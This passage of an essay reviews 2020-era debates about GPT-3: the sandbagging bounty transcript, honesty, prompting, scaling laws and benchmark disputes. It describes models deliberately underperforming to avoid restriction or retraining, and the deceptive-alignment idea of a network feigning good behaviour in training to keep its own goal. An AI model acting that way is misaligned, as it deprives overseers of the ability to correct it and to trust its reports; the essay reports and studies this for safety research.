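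The transcript suggests that GPT-3 was more likely unable to solve the sequences than imitating a student who couldn't. By one reader's count, John got 18 of 32 right, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 30 per cent of the time. GPT-3 wrote at one point that John had answered everything correctly by the end of the lesson, and later had him miss a sequence whose answer he had already heard. The strongest evidence is that GPT-3 also had the teacher give wrong feedback, which Breitman had edited out of the final version. Imitating a weak student would not explain the teacher's mistakes.

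To play John on purpose, GPT-3 would also have to keep track of what John did not know. A commenter had tried something similar with a story about Bob, who pretends to read a book in French, which he doesn't speak. A friend then asks him for a summary. Only about 30 per cent of GPT-3's continuations were decent, such as Bob saying he hadn't understood the book.

Other readers looked for better ways to teach GPT-3 the parentheses task. One tried prompts featuring mathematicians, a pocket calculator and an imaginary programming session in AI Dungeon, but none worked reliably. A character who was supposed to write examples got stuck repeating opening parentheses. A person with direct access to GPT-3 reported four correct answers out of four on short sequences, a result that guessing by coin flip would produce one time in sixteen. Another found that GPT-3 was bad at bare parentheses but could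 repair them in expressions such as f(f(f(x))). GPT-3 probably had a weak ability that depended heavily on the prompt, and John's lesson was a poor prompt for it.

About five years later, the Alignment Forum's *Bounties & Prizes (active)* page still listed the reward, so OpenAI had probably not claimed it, although somebody may have forgotten to change the tag.

### A clever character and a dull one

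One commenter proposed a test that did not require looking inside the model. The tester writes two openings, one introducing a clever person and the other a dull one, and follows each with the same question. The tester then supplies the correct and incorrect answers and records the probability GPT-3 assigns to each. If GPT-3 could answer correctly but was giving worse answers to fit the character, the correct answer should be much more probable after the clever opening.

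Suppose the question is whether a certain sequence is balanced. All the numbers here are invented. After the clever opening, GPT-3 gives the correct word a probability of 0.60 and the wrong word 0.15, with the rest spread over other words. The correct word's share of the two is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 80 per cent. After the dull opening, both words get 0.30, so the share is 50 per cent. One question is not enough, because a character who says "balanced" to everything would look clever whenever the answer happened to be "balanced". The tester should average over equal numbers of balanced and unbalanced sequences. The commenter also suggested making the problems steadily harder, which might give something like this:

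| Pairs of parentheses (invented results) | Share for the correct answer, clever character | Share for the correct answer, dull character |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% |
| 8 | 51% | 50% |

With two pairs, the dull character does worse than chance. To be wrong that consistently, the model must be using the right answer in some form. Another commenter suggested looking for this by prompting GPT-3 to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. With four pairs, the clever opening brings out an ability that the dull one doesn't, but the dull character may only be guessing, in which case "pretending" is a poor description. With eight pairs, neither opening brings out any ability, though a third opening might.

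The commenter thought anyone with access to GPT-3 could easily earn the $1,000. The proposed experiment would have been a good one, but Yudkowsky had asked about one particular run, and he would pay only OpenAI. Comparing other prompts can provide evidence for or against GPT-3 having held back in John's lesson, but it doesn't show what happened in that run.

Researchers now use the word "sandbagging", which Yudkowsky also used in his offer, for a model knowingly underperforming on a test. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 produced much clearer cases than John. Some models, after reading that a high score would lead their developers to restrict or retrain them, gave wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer, and sometimes wrote out the plan in their working. Those models were acting on a reason to do badly, and the sceptics of 2020 were right that the transcript showed no such reason.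 When a model does not write its plan down, researchers have had mixed success at catching it. Training it further on correct answers often recovers the ability, but that takes more effort than asking again with a better prompt.

### What honesty would mean for GPT-3

Earlier that July, Abram Demski of MIRI had asked a related question in *How "honest" is GPT-3?* (2020). GPT-3 had plainly learned a lot about the world, but nobody had trained it to be honest, and Demski wanted to know whether its statements drew directly on that knowledge. He had noticed a conversation about cat puns, published by Branwen, in which GPT-3 offered the line "You didn't eat all my fish, did you?" as a pun and explained that one could replace "fish" with "cats". The joke and the explanation were wrong in oddly matching ways. Demski asked whether GPT-3 was reporting why it had produced the line or only imitating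 a person who explains a pun.

Demski described three possibilities. GPT-3 might be bad at both making and explaining puns, with no understanding shared between the two tasks, and so be too limited for "honest" to mean much. It might use the same poor understanding of puns for both tasks, and so be answering honestly to the best of its understanding. Or it might understand puns well and deliberately fail to explain them, imitating people who can't, which would be the most impressive of the three. He guessed, without much confidence, that the first was correct.

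He also proposed training GPT-3 further only on making puns, then checking whether its explanations improved too. If they did, GPT-3 would seem to use the same model of how puns work for both tasks. This would still not establish that its explanations were honest. Paul Christiano had described a strategy in which an AI system uses its understanding of the world to find the answers that people will rate as plausible, and such a system would also draw on its knowledge of puns. The experiment could rule out only a cruder kind of dishonesty, in which explanations have nothing to do with reasons.

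Branwen ran a simpler test, asking GPT-3 to explain jokes that it had not just made up in conversation. He wrote that it "fails abysmally". For a joke whose punchline was "Cantaloupe", its explanation was that the puns were on "cantaloupe" and "cantaloupes". Branwen thought this was probably because GPT-3 receives text as tokens, which hide how words are spelled and so how they sound. He concluded that it could not interpret puns "honestly or not". Another commenter, Donald Hobson, wondered whether GPT-3 was imitating the feeble chatbots whose transcripts were already on the web. Branwen had considered this too, but had noticed no difference in quality between prompts that mentioned an AI and prompts that didn't.

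Demski had said that fluent explanations of other people's puns would point to the first situation. GPT-3 produced none, so the test did not settle his question. The third situation became hard to believe, however, because nobody had found a prompt that made GPT-3 good at puns. Demski's question about honesty was a good one, but puns were a poor way to study it because GPT-3 had so little ability with them.

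### Is a bad prompt an alignment failure?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought that finding the right prompt was a small version of the alignment problem. GPT-3 could add small numbers, but it often needed a few worked sums in the prompt to do so. Wentworth argued in July 2020 that the hard part was specifying the task so that the system did it. For a model that imitates human writing, this means finding a prompt that, in a real human text, would probably be followed by what one wants. He used "capability" to mean how well the model predicts such texts. GPT-3 could not do long addition with any prompt, so that was a failure of capability.

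Wentworth thought capability was still the main limit on GPT-3's usefulness, but he expected alignment to become the bottleneck soon. Developers knew they could improve capability by making models larger and training them on more data, but nobody had a comparable plan for getting models to do what users wanted. He expected this to bring money to alignment work, most of which would go to tricks that were barely good enough. He also expected the problem to get much harder once models knew more than people. To get a design for a cheap fusion generator, a user would need a prompt that human writers usually follow with a working design. In practice, people follow text introducing such a design with crackpottery or science fiction, so a model that imitated them well would too, even if it had the knowledge to do better. In a draft entry for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah called the general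 point clearly correct.

John Maxwell, a frequent commenter, did not. He worried that "the alignment problem" was turning into a name for whatever separates a current system from an ideal one. Suppose somebody trains a program to sort words into things people like and things they dislike, and it does badly because its numerical representation of the words is too crude. Some people would call that an alignment failure, he thought, although a better representation would fix it. Giving a program examples of what one wants was also nothing new, since it is how supervised learning works. Maxwell regarded text completion as a detail of the product OpenAI happened to sell, and thought a few months of engineering and user feedback could gain more than clever prompts did. (He went on to argue that GPT-3 had weakened the old argument from the complexity of value, which took over most of the thread.)

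Wentworth replied that his definition already excluded the case of the crude representation, because a failure that better prediction would fix was not an alignment failure. This answers the charge that he was counting *any* shortfall as misalignment, but the distinction is hard to apply to a real model. When GPT-3 rejected the question about Hawaiian rainbows, a better prompt might have helped, or a better model that did not give single words too much weight. By Wentworth's test the mistake was probably a failure of capability, though Sabeti had treated a very similar mistake, about hard drives, as a fault in his prompt and had fixed it by changing the prompt.

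Maxwell and Wentworth also disagreed about using examples to tell a machine what to do. Maxwell imagined a system that writes software from a description. Wentworth answered that programmers had long known that writing a full specification and having someone build it in one go works badly. Maxwell thought this was because programmers are slow and expensive. If a machine could produce the code for almost nothing, the user could look at the result, change the description and run it again. Maxwell's view was closer to how people came to use language models for programming.

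Wentworth was also largely right about the remedy. OpenAI later fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations and human ratings to make InstructGPT, which did what users asked with much less work on the prompt. The company did this because a model that could do a task but didn't was worth less to its customers, as Wentworth had said it would be. Developers have since made the fusion problem less severe by also rewarding models for correct answers, so the models are no longer limited to what a person would probably have written. This is easiest where a program can check the answer, as it can with a sum or a formal proof. It is much harder with a design for a fusion generator, because somebody has to build the generator to check that it works.

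## Benchmark results and scaling curves

A single transcript is poor evidence of what a model ten times larger would do. OpenAI's researchers had better evidence because they had trained models of many sizes and measured them all the same way. Their graphs persuaded some people on the forums that intelligence was mostly a matter of scale, but left others unimpressed.

### A formula for loss

In January 2020, four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described how loss changes as models grow. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. Loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying a model's size by a given factor always multiplied its loss by the same fraction. For models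 with plenty of text and plenty of training, the formula that fitted best was

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, a reduction of about 5 per cent.

The formula can be used to predict how much lower GPT-3's loss would be than GPT-2's. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. Dividing 8.8 × 10¹³ by 1.5 × 10⁹ gives about 58,700, and raising that to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30. The same steps for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters give 1.60, which is 30 per cent lower. A loss of 2.30 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in ten, and a loss of 1.60 means about one in five. GPT-3 had too little text and training to reach 1.60, but Brown and colleagues found that loss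 continued to follow a power law in compute for two more orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure.

Most of the experiments used the transformer, the type of network in GPT-2 and GPT-3. The details of the network's design had little effect on the loss. For example, a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model about five times larger and training it on only about twice as much text. They favored larger models even though loss falls slightly faster with extra text than with extra parameters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, and attributes the large size of models such as GPT-3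 to this advice.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their advice to increase training data much more slowly than compute could not hold forever. The loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss achievable with so little text. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that models might by then have learned everything predictable in language. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so it was already fairly close to that point.

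Loss is an average over every token, most of which are easy to predict, so one can't tell from a loss of 1.60 what a model can do, such as whether it can add or translate. Kaplan and colleagues compared the fall in loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth for decades without revealing which technologies are behind it. They left open whether lower loss would bring better results on particular tasks.

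### What GPT-3 scored

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, each on 300 billion tokens, and gave them the same tests. Average scores across 42 benchmarks rose smoothly with size, and rose faster when the prompt contained examples, though results on individual tests varied much more.

| Test, with examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | For comparison |
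|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% | over 50% at 13 billion parameters, under 20% at 6.7 billion and below |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 80.2% | under 10% at 13 billion parameters |
| SAT analogies | 65.2% | 57% for the average college applicant, 20% for guessing |
| SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks | 71.8 | 69.0 for BERT-Large, 89.0 for the best fine-tuned model |
| WiC, one of the eight: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 49.4% | 50% for guessing |

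BERT-Large was a Google model from 2018, about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, which its users fine-tuned separately for each task.

The arithmetic scores caused the most argument. GPT-3 might have memorised sums from the web, so Brown and colleagues searched its training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus". They found 17 of the additions, and 2 of their 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's mistakes often came from failing to carry a one, which they took as a sign that it was computing the answers.

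Readers on LessWrong doubted both arguments that GPT-3 had not simply memorised its sums. Searching the training data for two exact forms would miss sums written in other ways, such as a diet page that adds 200 calories to 150 in the middle of a sentence. And a program that had memorised the single-digit sums and applied them column by column would also fail to carry. This second objection is a good one, but it does not fit GPT-3's scores. The units digits of two random numbers add up to less than ten 55 per cent of the time, so a program that never carried would get 55 per cent of two-digit additions right and about 30 per cent of three-digit ones. GPT-3 did far better, so it must usually have carried. The 13-billion-parameter model scored about the same as a program that never carried on two digits, but much worse on three.

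The analogy questions came from an American college entrance exam, which used them until 2005. In one, "audacious" is to "boldness" as "sanctimonious" is to "hypocrisy". GPT-3 beat the 13-billion-parameter model by more than ten percentage points when the prompt included examples. Its score fell to 53.7 per cent without them, a little below the average applicant's.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 could use invented words such as "farduddle" in sentences, a task that psychologists give to young children. GPT-3 succeeded five times out of five, including the slightly awkward "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", and the team had not retried or left out any prompts. Forum readers took the result to be six out of six, but a person had written the first sentence to show GPT-3 what to do. Five sentences are very few, especially compared with the 2,000 problems in each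 arithmetic test.

### "A disappointing paper"

Within days of the GPT-3 paper's release, nostalgebraist (2020) criticized it in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. The critic was enthusiastic about the technology, ran a Tumblr bot on GPT-2, and had read thousands of the bot's posts. One complaint was that GPT-3 was only a bigger version of GPT-2, with the same design. GPT-2 had revealed that a much larger transformer could do remarkable things, but by May 2020 several laboratories had built even larger ones and this was common knowledge.

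Nostalgebraist also criticized the evidence for few-shot learning, which the paper presented as its main discovery. On SuperGLUE, the first example improved the score, but nostalgebraist thought the score stayed pretty flat after that, which is not what one would expect from a model that was learning as it read. A graph of a task in which the model removes stray symbols from words was more impressive. The benchmark scores were middling, since fine-tuned models still did much better on SuperGLUE. Nostalgebraist found the result with invented words more remarkable than most of the others and could not see why the paper treated it as minor.

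The arithmetic tests puzzled nostalgebraist most, because each prompt contained 50 solved sums. If GPT-3 had learned ordinary addition from the web, it should not need 50 examples to identify the task as addition. The examples would matter a great deal if GPT-3 could learn *any* formal system from a prompt, but nostalgebraist doubted that a language model had such a startling degree of general reasoning. Tests on "fake arithmetic", in which the symbols have new meanings, could help distinguish the two explanations, because a general reasoner should do nearly as well on fake sums as on real ones.

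Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting, liked this test and suggested defining a made-up operation "@" by a few examples. Another commenter, dxu, warned that many people would fail it too. Nobody in the thread reported trying it. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues ran a similar test in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asking language models to add in unfamiliar number bases. GPT-4 did much worse in base 9 than in base 10, but far better than chance, so both explanations seem to have been partly right, at least for that later model.

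Kokotajlo's main reply was that the GPT-2 paper had implied the same design would become more capable and more general as it grew, and "Now they've confirmed that prediction." For a while this was the top-voted comment on the post. Nostalgebraist agreed with him about the facts, but answered that the result confirmed something already familiar. Kokotajlo had also heard of the earlier large transformers, but deep down he had expected a catch. GPT-3 raised his confidence from perhaps 60 per cent to 90 that language models would keep improving with size. He was right that a confirmed prediction is useful even when it surprises nobody, because many plausible trends in AI had stopped.

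The more technical argument was about the graphs for individual tasks in the paper's appendix. Nostalgebraist saw that many curves had mostly levelled off by 175 billion parameters, including those for WiC, most of the reading tests and ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Other curves were too noisy to show a trend. Nostalgebraist therefore thought few-shot learning did not look like a route to human-level performance. Dxu looked at the same graphs and saw abilities appearing abruptly, like water freezing, and listed eight tasks on which scores had suddenly started to climb at some model size. On this view, a flat curve might only mean that the model was still too small. This worried Nostalgebraist enough to check again, and Nostalgebraist concluded that the supposed jumps were noise.

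Dxu and nostalgebraist were each right about some of the tasks. One test on dxu's list, CB, has fewer than 60 questions in the set used for these graphs, so luck can easily move a model's score by six points. The hardest part of ANLI has 1,500 questions, and Brown and colleagues estimated a random error of only 1.2 points for it. The smaller models all scored close to chance there, while GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned system, a gain that is very unlikely to be noise. WiC weakened nostalgebraist's case for a different reason. GPT-3 had scored no better than chance with any of the phrasings that Brown and colleagues tried, but a user named Matt Brockman later closed half the gap to the fine-tuned models with a better prompt, which showed that the flat curve was due to the earlier prompts.

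Reviewing the post about 18 months later, nostalgebraist stood by most of it but withdrew the claim that the paper was about the least interesting one imaginable on transformers. Nostalgebraist had also misjudged OpenAI's intentions, thinking it obvious that no one would use few-shot prompts for practical work when a few days of preparing fine-tuning data gave better results. OpenAI then launched a commercial service based on prompts, which "blindsided" nostalgebraist.

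### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen reads the same graphs the opposite way in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a long essay started in 2020 and edited since. It defends what Branwen calls the strong scaling hypothesis, that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train larger and larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on enough varied data. Branwen attributes a weaker version to DeepMind, in which size matters but researchers must still discover the right algorithm for each part of a mind, one at a time.

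Branwen had expected the scaling curves to bend before 100 billion parameters, because several models between GPT-2 and GPT-3 had seemed to show shrinking gains. GPT-3 had nearly twice that many parameters and its curve had not bent, so he saw no particular reason to expect the next model's curve to bend.

The next premise, which Branwen calls the blessings of scale, is that large networks are qualitatively better than small ones. Networks will memorise their training data if that is enough to do well in training. In the video game CoinRun, programs trained on a few hundred levels learn those levels individually, while programs trained on thousands start to handle new levels. Addition might work the same way. A small network can store thousands of separate sums in less capacity than a general method for adding would need, but it cannot store every sum on the web, and at some point the general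 method takes less capacity than storing them all. This would explain why arithmetic appeared suddenly between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

Branwen then argues that predicting text well enough requires understanding it. A network first learns that "e" is more common than "z", then learns words, then which words go together, and each stage reduces the loss by less than the one before. By the time it learns that Janelle is a "she", the reductions are tiny. Choosing the right pronoun instead of guessing between "he" and "she" saves one bit, which is less than 0.02 bits per character over a sentence of some 70 characters, yet a reader notices the wrong pronoun at once. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and thinks the remaining gap between people and models consists of things like knowing that ice cream does not melt in a freezer, or keeping track of who is plotting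 against whom at a dinner party. On this view, a model that closed the gap would have learned all of these things.

The last premise is about the cost of training. GPT-3 cost about $5 million, and Branwen thought a model a hundred times larger would cost at most a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project.

Branwen considered the claim about prediction "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing, because it felt like a magic trick. Many methods would produce intelligence given unlimited resources, but that doesn't make them useful. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or the network might use all its capacity on trivia. Branwen was persuaded because GPT-3 had learned so much at a size that was affordable to train. The case therefore depends heavily on how large the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 really was.

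Branwen measured that step by saying that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. This seems to mix units, since the GPT-2 figure is in bits and the GPT-3 figure appears to be in nats, the unit Kaplan and colleagues used. If so, the loss fell by only about 25 per cent, because GPT-2's loss in nats is about 2.3. Branwen also estimated that a thousand times more compute would reduce GPT-3's loss by about another 28 per cent. If anything, the correction strengthens Branwen's case, because a reader impressed by the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 should have expected another at least as large. Branwen admitted, however, that nobody knew what abilities it would bring.

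Branwen complained that most AI researchers had ignored GPT-3 or sneered at it. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 took it more seriously. They thought it remarkable that its abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected much larger models to be even better at learning new skills from examples.

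Rohin Shah had moved in this direction in 2019, nearly a year before Kaplan and colleagues published their formula. He was surprised by how little extra size and data GPT-2 needed, and he thought its results strongly supported the idea that enough compute and varied data could produce generally capable AI. He called GPT-3 a "powerful demonstration" of a similar hypothesis, that training on sufficiently diverse tasks could lead to general reasoning, though he too was puzzled that it needed 50 examples to recognise addition.

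### How few is few?

In May 2021, Perez, Kiela and Cho pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers had been using far more examples than they counted. A prompt might contain only five examples, but researchers had often chosen its wording by trying several versions on a large set of questions with known answers, which someone with only five examples could not do.

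"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" (2021) tested how well prompts can be chosen using only a few examples. It covered nine models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, and used questions about facts such as where Dante was born. Each of 41 kinds of fact had about 12 possible prompts and five examples. One selection method put four of the examples into the prompt, checked how well the model predicted the fifth, and repeated this with each example held out in turn. The chosen prompts were on average 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones, and only slightly better than prompts picked at random. About a quarter of the time, the chosen prompt did a good deal worse than the average prompt. For the largest GPT-3 model, the method found the best prompt 21 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for a random pick.

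Shah (2021), in the newsletter issue *How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, read the same results a little more mildly and put the exaggeration at 3 to 5 points on this test. He added that researchers might also have tuned other parts of their methods on the extra examples. A few points do not erase the gap between GPT-3 and its smaller versions on three-digit sums, but the finding undermines the idea that GPT-3 had learned as people do, from only a handful of examples.

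Nostalgebraist returned to the subject that July as nost, in the essay about why larger language models might disappoint, and this time considered the enthusiasts' argument carefully. Nost accepted that loss would keep falling with compute and data, that it might fall to the true unpredictability of text, and that a model that reached this point would have a large fraction of all human abilities. But nost did not accept that models would become smarter *fast enough to matter*. Nost thought the useful abilities might depend on a final reduction in loss so small that nobody could afford the compute to achieve it. The enthusiasts' only answer was that GPT-3 was already much smarter than GPT-2, and nost thought that few-shot scores could not establish this.

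GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large on most tasks. Nost argued that either GPT-3 was far more capable than its scores suggested, or making the network 500 times larger than BERT's had added hardly anything, and that nobody could find out which by prompting. The comparison is a little unfair, since BERT had trained on 125,000 SuperGLUE examples and GPT-3 saw 32 per task. Nost later withdrew the claim that nobody could tell. Researchers had already found a way to train a prompt made of numbers instead of words, which let GPT models match BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE.

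Nost also described an experiment by the pseudonymous writer janus on how GPT-3 failed to translate French when the prompt contained no examples. Often it produced a blank line or more French instead of a translation. When it did translate, it seemed to do so about as well as it did with examples. The examples made it clear that the task was translation, which GPT-3 could already do. This probably accounts for many of the gains from examples in the GPT-3 paper, but perhaps not all of them. GPT-3 could strip stray punctuation from a word 8 per cent of the time with no examples and 67 per cent with a hundred, and few of the web pages it was trained on can have included that task.

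Small models' top answers also understated what the models had learned. OpenAI had reported that a model with 100 million parameters identifies every president as George Washington. Nost gave the GPT-2 models a dated list of presidents and looked at the probabilities they assigned to each next name. Even when a small model's top prediction was wrong, the right president was often among its ten most likely. Nost concluded that abilities grow gradually with scale and almost never appear suddenly, with GPT-3's arithmetic as the one known exception.

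That conclusion did not last until the essay was published. In November 2021 nost added a note that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tests, showed a sudden jump on two tasks at around 100 billion parameters. A reader later remarked that Google's PaLM, with about 500 billion parameters, had seemed to jump on about a quarter of the BIG-Bench tasks. All-or-nothing marking may exaggerate such jumps, though they still matter to anyone who needs correct answers. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a three-digit answer roughly doubles, from 45 to 93 per cent, the share of answers it gets entirely right rises about ninefold, from 9 to 80 per cent.

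### More text and better methods

Branwen and nost had both worked from the curves of Kaplan and colleagues, but in March 2022 DeepMind showed that an important part of Kaplan's work was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text. The team tested this by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and training it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat GPT-3, and it did better on nearly every benchmark than Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about as much compute but had four times the parameters and less than a quarter of the training text.

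Hoffmann and colleagues thought that Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong partly because of how they set the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made to the parameters during training. Developers usually lower it gradually until the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule of one fixed length, and a run stopped partway through such a schedule does worse than one planned to end there.

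Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, and GPT-3 on fewer than two. By the new rule, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's compute to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. All eight models in the GPT-3 paper had trained on the same amount of text, so the largest had by far the least text per parameter, which may be why some of nostalgebraist's curves were flat. The new rule also removed the conflict that Kaplan and colleagues had found in their own formulas, which came from increasing the amount of text too slowly as models grew. It did not refute the scaling hypothesis, but it made parameter counts a poor guide to ability and Branwen's earlier worry about running out of text more pressing.

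Nost had expected the larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal", with no kind of intelligence that GPT-2 lacked, and weaker at abstract reasoning than in their other abilities. That prediction has failed badly, because language models now produce original mathematical proofs. Branwen's expectations have held up much better. But scaling up text prediction cannot fully explain the improvement since GPT-3, because developers now also train models by reinforcement, rewarding correct answers, and let them write out long chains of working before they reply.

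The 2020 formulas can be used to estimate roughly how much extra compute would improve a model without better methods. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would use about 320 times the compute of GPT-3. Loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so it would be only 25 per cent lower, about the same drop as from GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-3 got only a quarter of four-digit sums right. It seems doubtful that another drop of that size would have been enough for a model to produce original proofs, though this can't be determined from loss alone.

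The strong scaling hypothesis was therefore a better guide to what AI would achieve than to the methods that would be needed. Researchers had to keep inventing better ways to train models, though they did not have to rebuild the brain piece by piece, which Branwen thought DeepMind believed was necessary. Nostalgebraist had seen a hint of this in 2021, estimating that because OpenAI chose a GPT-style model over a BERT-style one, it needed a model about a hundred times larger to get the same results on standard benchmarks. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, many of which need a lot of compute, so a laboratory that bet on scale in 2020 was also well placed to discover those methods.

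## Arguments about what a much larger text predictor would become

The scaling curves of 2020 were a fair guide to how well a larger model would predict text, but not to whether it would be a harmless mimic or have goals of its own. People on the forums called this imagined model GPT-N. They could not test it, so they argued from what they knew about training and about GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### Why a mimic might not be harmless

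orthonormal, the LessWrong writer who had mistaken a Dickinson poem for GPT-3's work, made the case for worry in *Developmental Stages of GPTs* (July 2020). orthonormal had long thought that an AI able to transform the world was one or two breakthroughs away. GPT-3 suggested that no breakthrough might be needed, only larger models of the same design.

The argument starts from the models' samples, in which each increase in size had added a level of coherence. The smaller models got the grammar right, and the larger ones could also keep to a topic and tone for longer and longer stretches. orthonormal compared this to the stages of a child's development. Branwen's account of training, in which a network learns letters, then words, then facts about the world, gives some reason to expect a regular order. But three models are weak evidence of a pattern, and the probabilities nostalgebraist later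 examined looked more like steady growth than separate stages.

If making models larger had made their text coherent, making them larger still might give them causal reasoning and planning. There was less evidence for this premise. One reader of the GPT-3 paper considered the model a very broad service rather than a path to general intelligence, because it followed prompts and did not come up with things to do. Someone replied in the same thread that it was obvious someone should connect the model to a program trained by reinforcement learning. For example, GPT-3 could process the wiki for the computer game NetHack to help a program learn to play it. If that worked, a larger successor to GPT-3 could become part of a planner even if predicting text never taught it to plan. Developers have since built roughly similar agents, though they train the language model itself by reinforcement learning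 and do not need a separate player.

orthonormal's last premise was that a mimic need not resemble, on the inside, the thing it mimics. A pocket calculator gives the same totals as a bookkeeper, but nobody would infer that it gets bored. In the same way, if GPT-N wrote like a kind person, this would show that it had read kind people and could predict them. orthonormal concluded that nobody should expect GPT-N to be harmless just because it had learned from human writing.

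That conclusion is modest and hard to dispute, but it only removes one reason to think GPT-N would be safe. Unlike the bookkeeper, the calculator also has no aims, and a GPT-N without aims might be quite safe. Anyone who expected harm needed a reason to think that training would give the model a goal.

### Goals that training might create

Evan Hubinger and colleagues had given the best-known reason a year earlier, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The Alignment Newsletter explained their idea with an example in which a computer searches through many possible programs for one that plays tic-tac-toe well. At first it finds programs that follow rules of thumb, such as taking the centre square. Eventually it may find one that looks ahead through the possible moves and picks the best. The search has then produced a program that itself searches,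 which Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimizer.

Training a neural network is a search through possible parameter settings, so it might produce a mesa-optimizer, a network with an objective of its own. That objective need not match the one the developers trained it on, as long as the two lead to similar behaviour on the training data. The usual example is evolution, which selected for creatures that leave many descendants and produced people, who pursue other things and use birth control. Hubinger and colleagues used the term "inner alignment" for the task of matching the network's objective to the training objective. Outer alignment is the task of choosing a training objective that matches what people want.

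They worried most about deceptive alignment. A network with a long-term goal might understand that training would change this goal if it misbehaved. It would then do well at the training task to avoid being changed and pursue its own goal after training, so good behaviour in tests would be no evidence against deceptive alignment.

In 2019 Shah was more worried about misaligned mesa-optimizers than about any other route from AI to human extinction. He thought gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's parameters, was a weak optimizer, so a very capable AI would probably need to learn a stronger one. But he noted that nobody had a good definition of optimization, and that existing systems were probably too weak to contain a mesa-optimizer. If one of them did, researchers might not be able to tell.

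GPT-3 seemed relevant to this worry because it picked up new tasks from a prompt in ways nobody had programmed. In his notes on the paper, Shah wrote that it gave the worry some support, because it was evidence that networks learn to reason generally, though not that they learn to search for ways to reach a goal of their own. People often missed this distinction. A model that works out how to use the made-up word "farduddle" in a sentence has done something general, but the only result is a likelier sentence. A model might even search through moves to predict a chess commentary, but it would still be doing so to predict the next word. The worry requires a goal beyond predicting the next word, and the GPT-3 paper gave no evidence of one.

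A model without an inner search could still be unsafe. Abram Demski distinguished between systems that compare many options before choosing one and systems that steer towards a target without comparing options. A heat-seeking missile is of the second kind, since it hits the aeroplane without being able to try out every path first. Shah thought that most of what people call intelligence was closer to the second kind.

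### Byrnes's doubts about the transformer

Steven Byrnes, who approached AI safety through theories of how the brain works, doubted that GPT-N would ever be capable enough for this to matter. He gave his reasons in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), but was so unsure of them that he almost deleted the post. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any mental task a person can.

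Byrnes believed that general intelligence might depend on comparing models of how an input could have been produced and choosing the one that fits best. He illustrated this with handwritten digits. The usual program takes the pixels of an image and computes a probability for each digit. The alternative has ten models, one for how people draw each digit, and picks the one that best accounts for the image. Byrnes thought the brain does something like this with a vast collection of small models, which can combine easily, like those for "purple" and "jar", or conflict, like those for "stationary" and "dancing".

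He suggested that GPT-3 had learned to approximate this process, and that this was why it seemed to have human-like concepts. But it could do so only within the range of its training text, and he expected it to behave strangely outside that range. On this view, orthonormal's mimic would resemble a person internally in ordinary situations but not in unfamiliar ones.

Byrnes thought GPT-N's most serious limit would be in handling new ideas. He was confident that it could learn a physics concept such as quantum capacitance from a large amount of text that used the concept. He doubted that it could learn the concept from one good explanation, as a physicist can, and doubted even more that it could invent the concept. GPT-N could work with a new idea in the prompt, but he thought this would take it no more than a couple of steps beyond the concepts people already used.

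Another limit was that GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token. It passes each token through 96 layers and then produces an output, however hard the question is, whereas a person who cannot find a camouflaged animal in a picture can keep looking.

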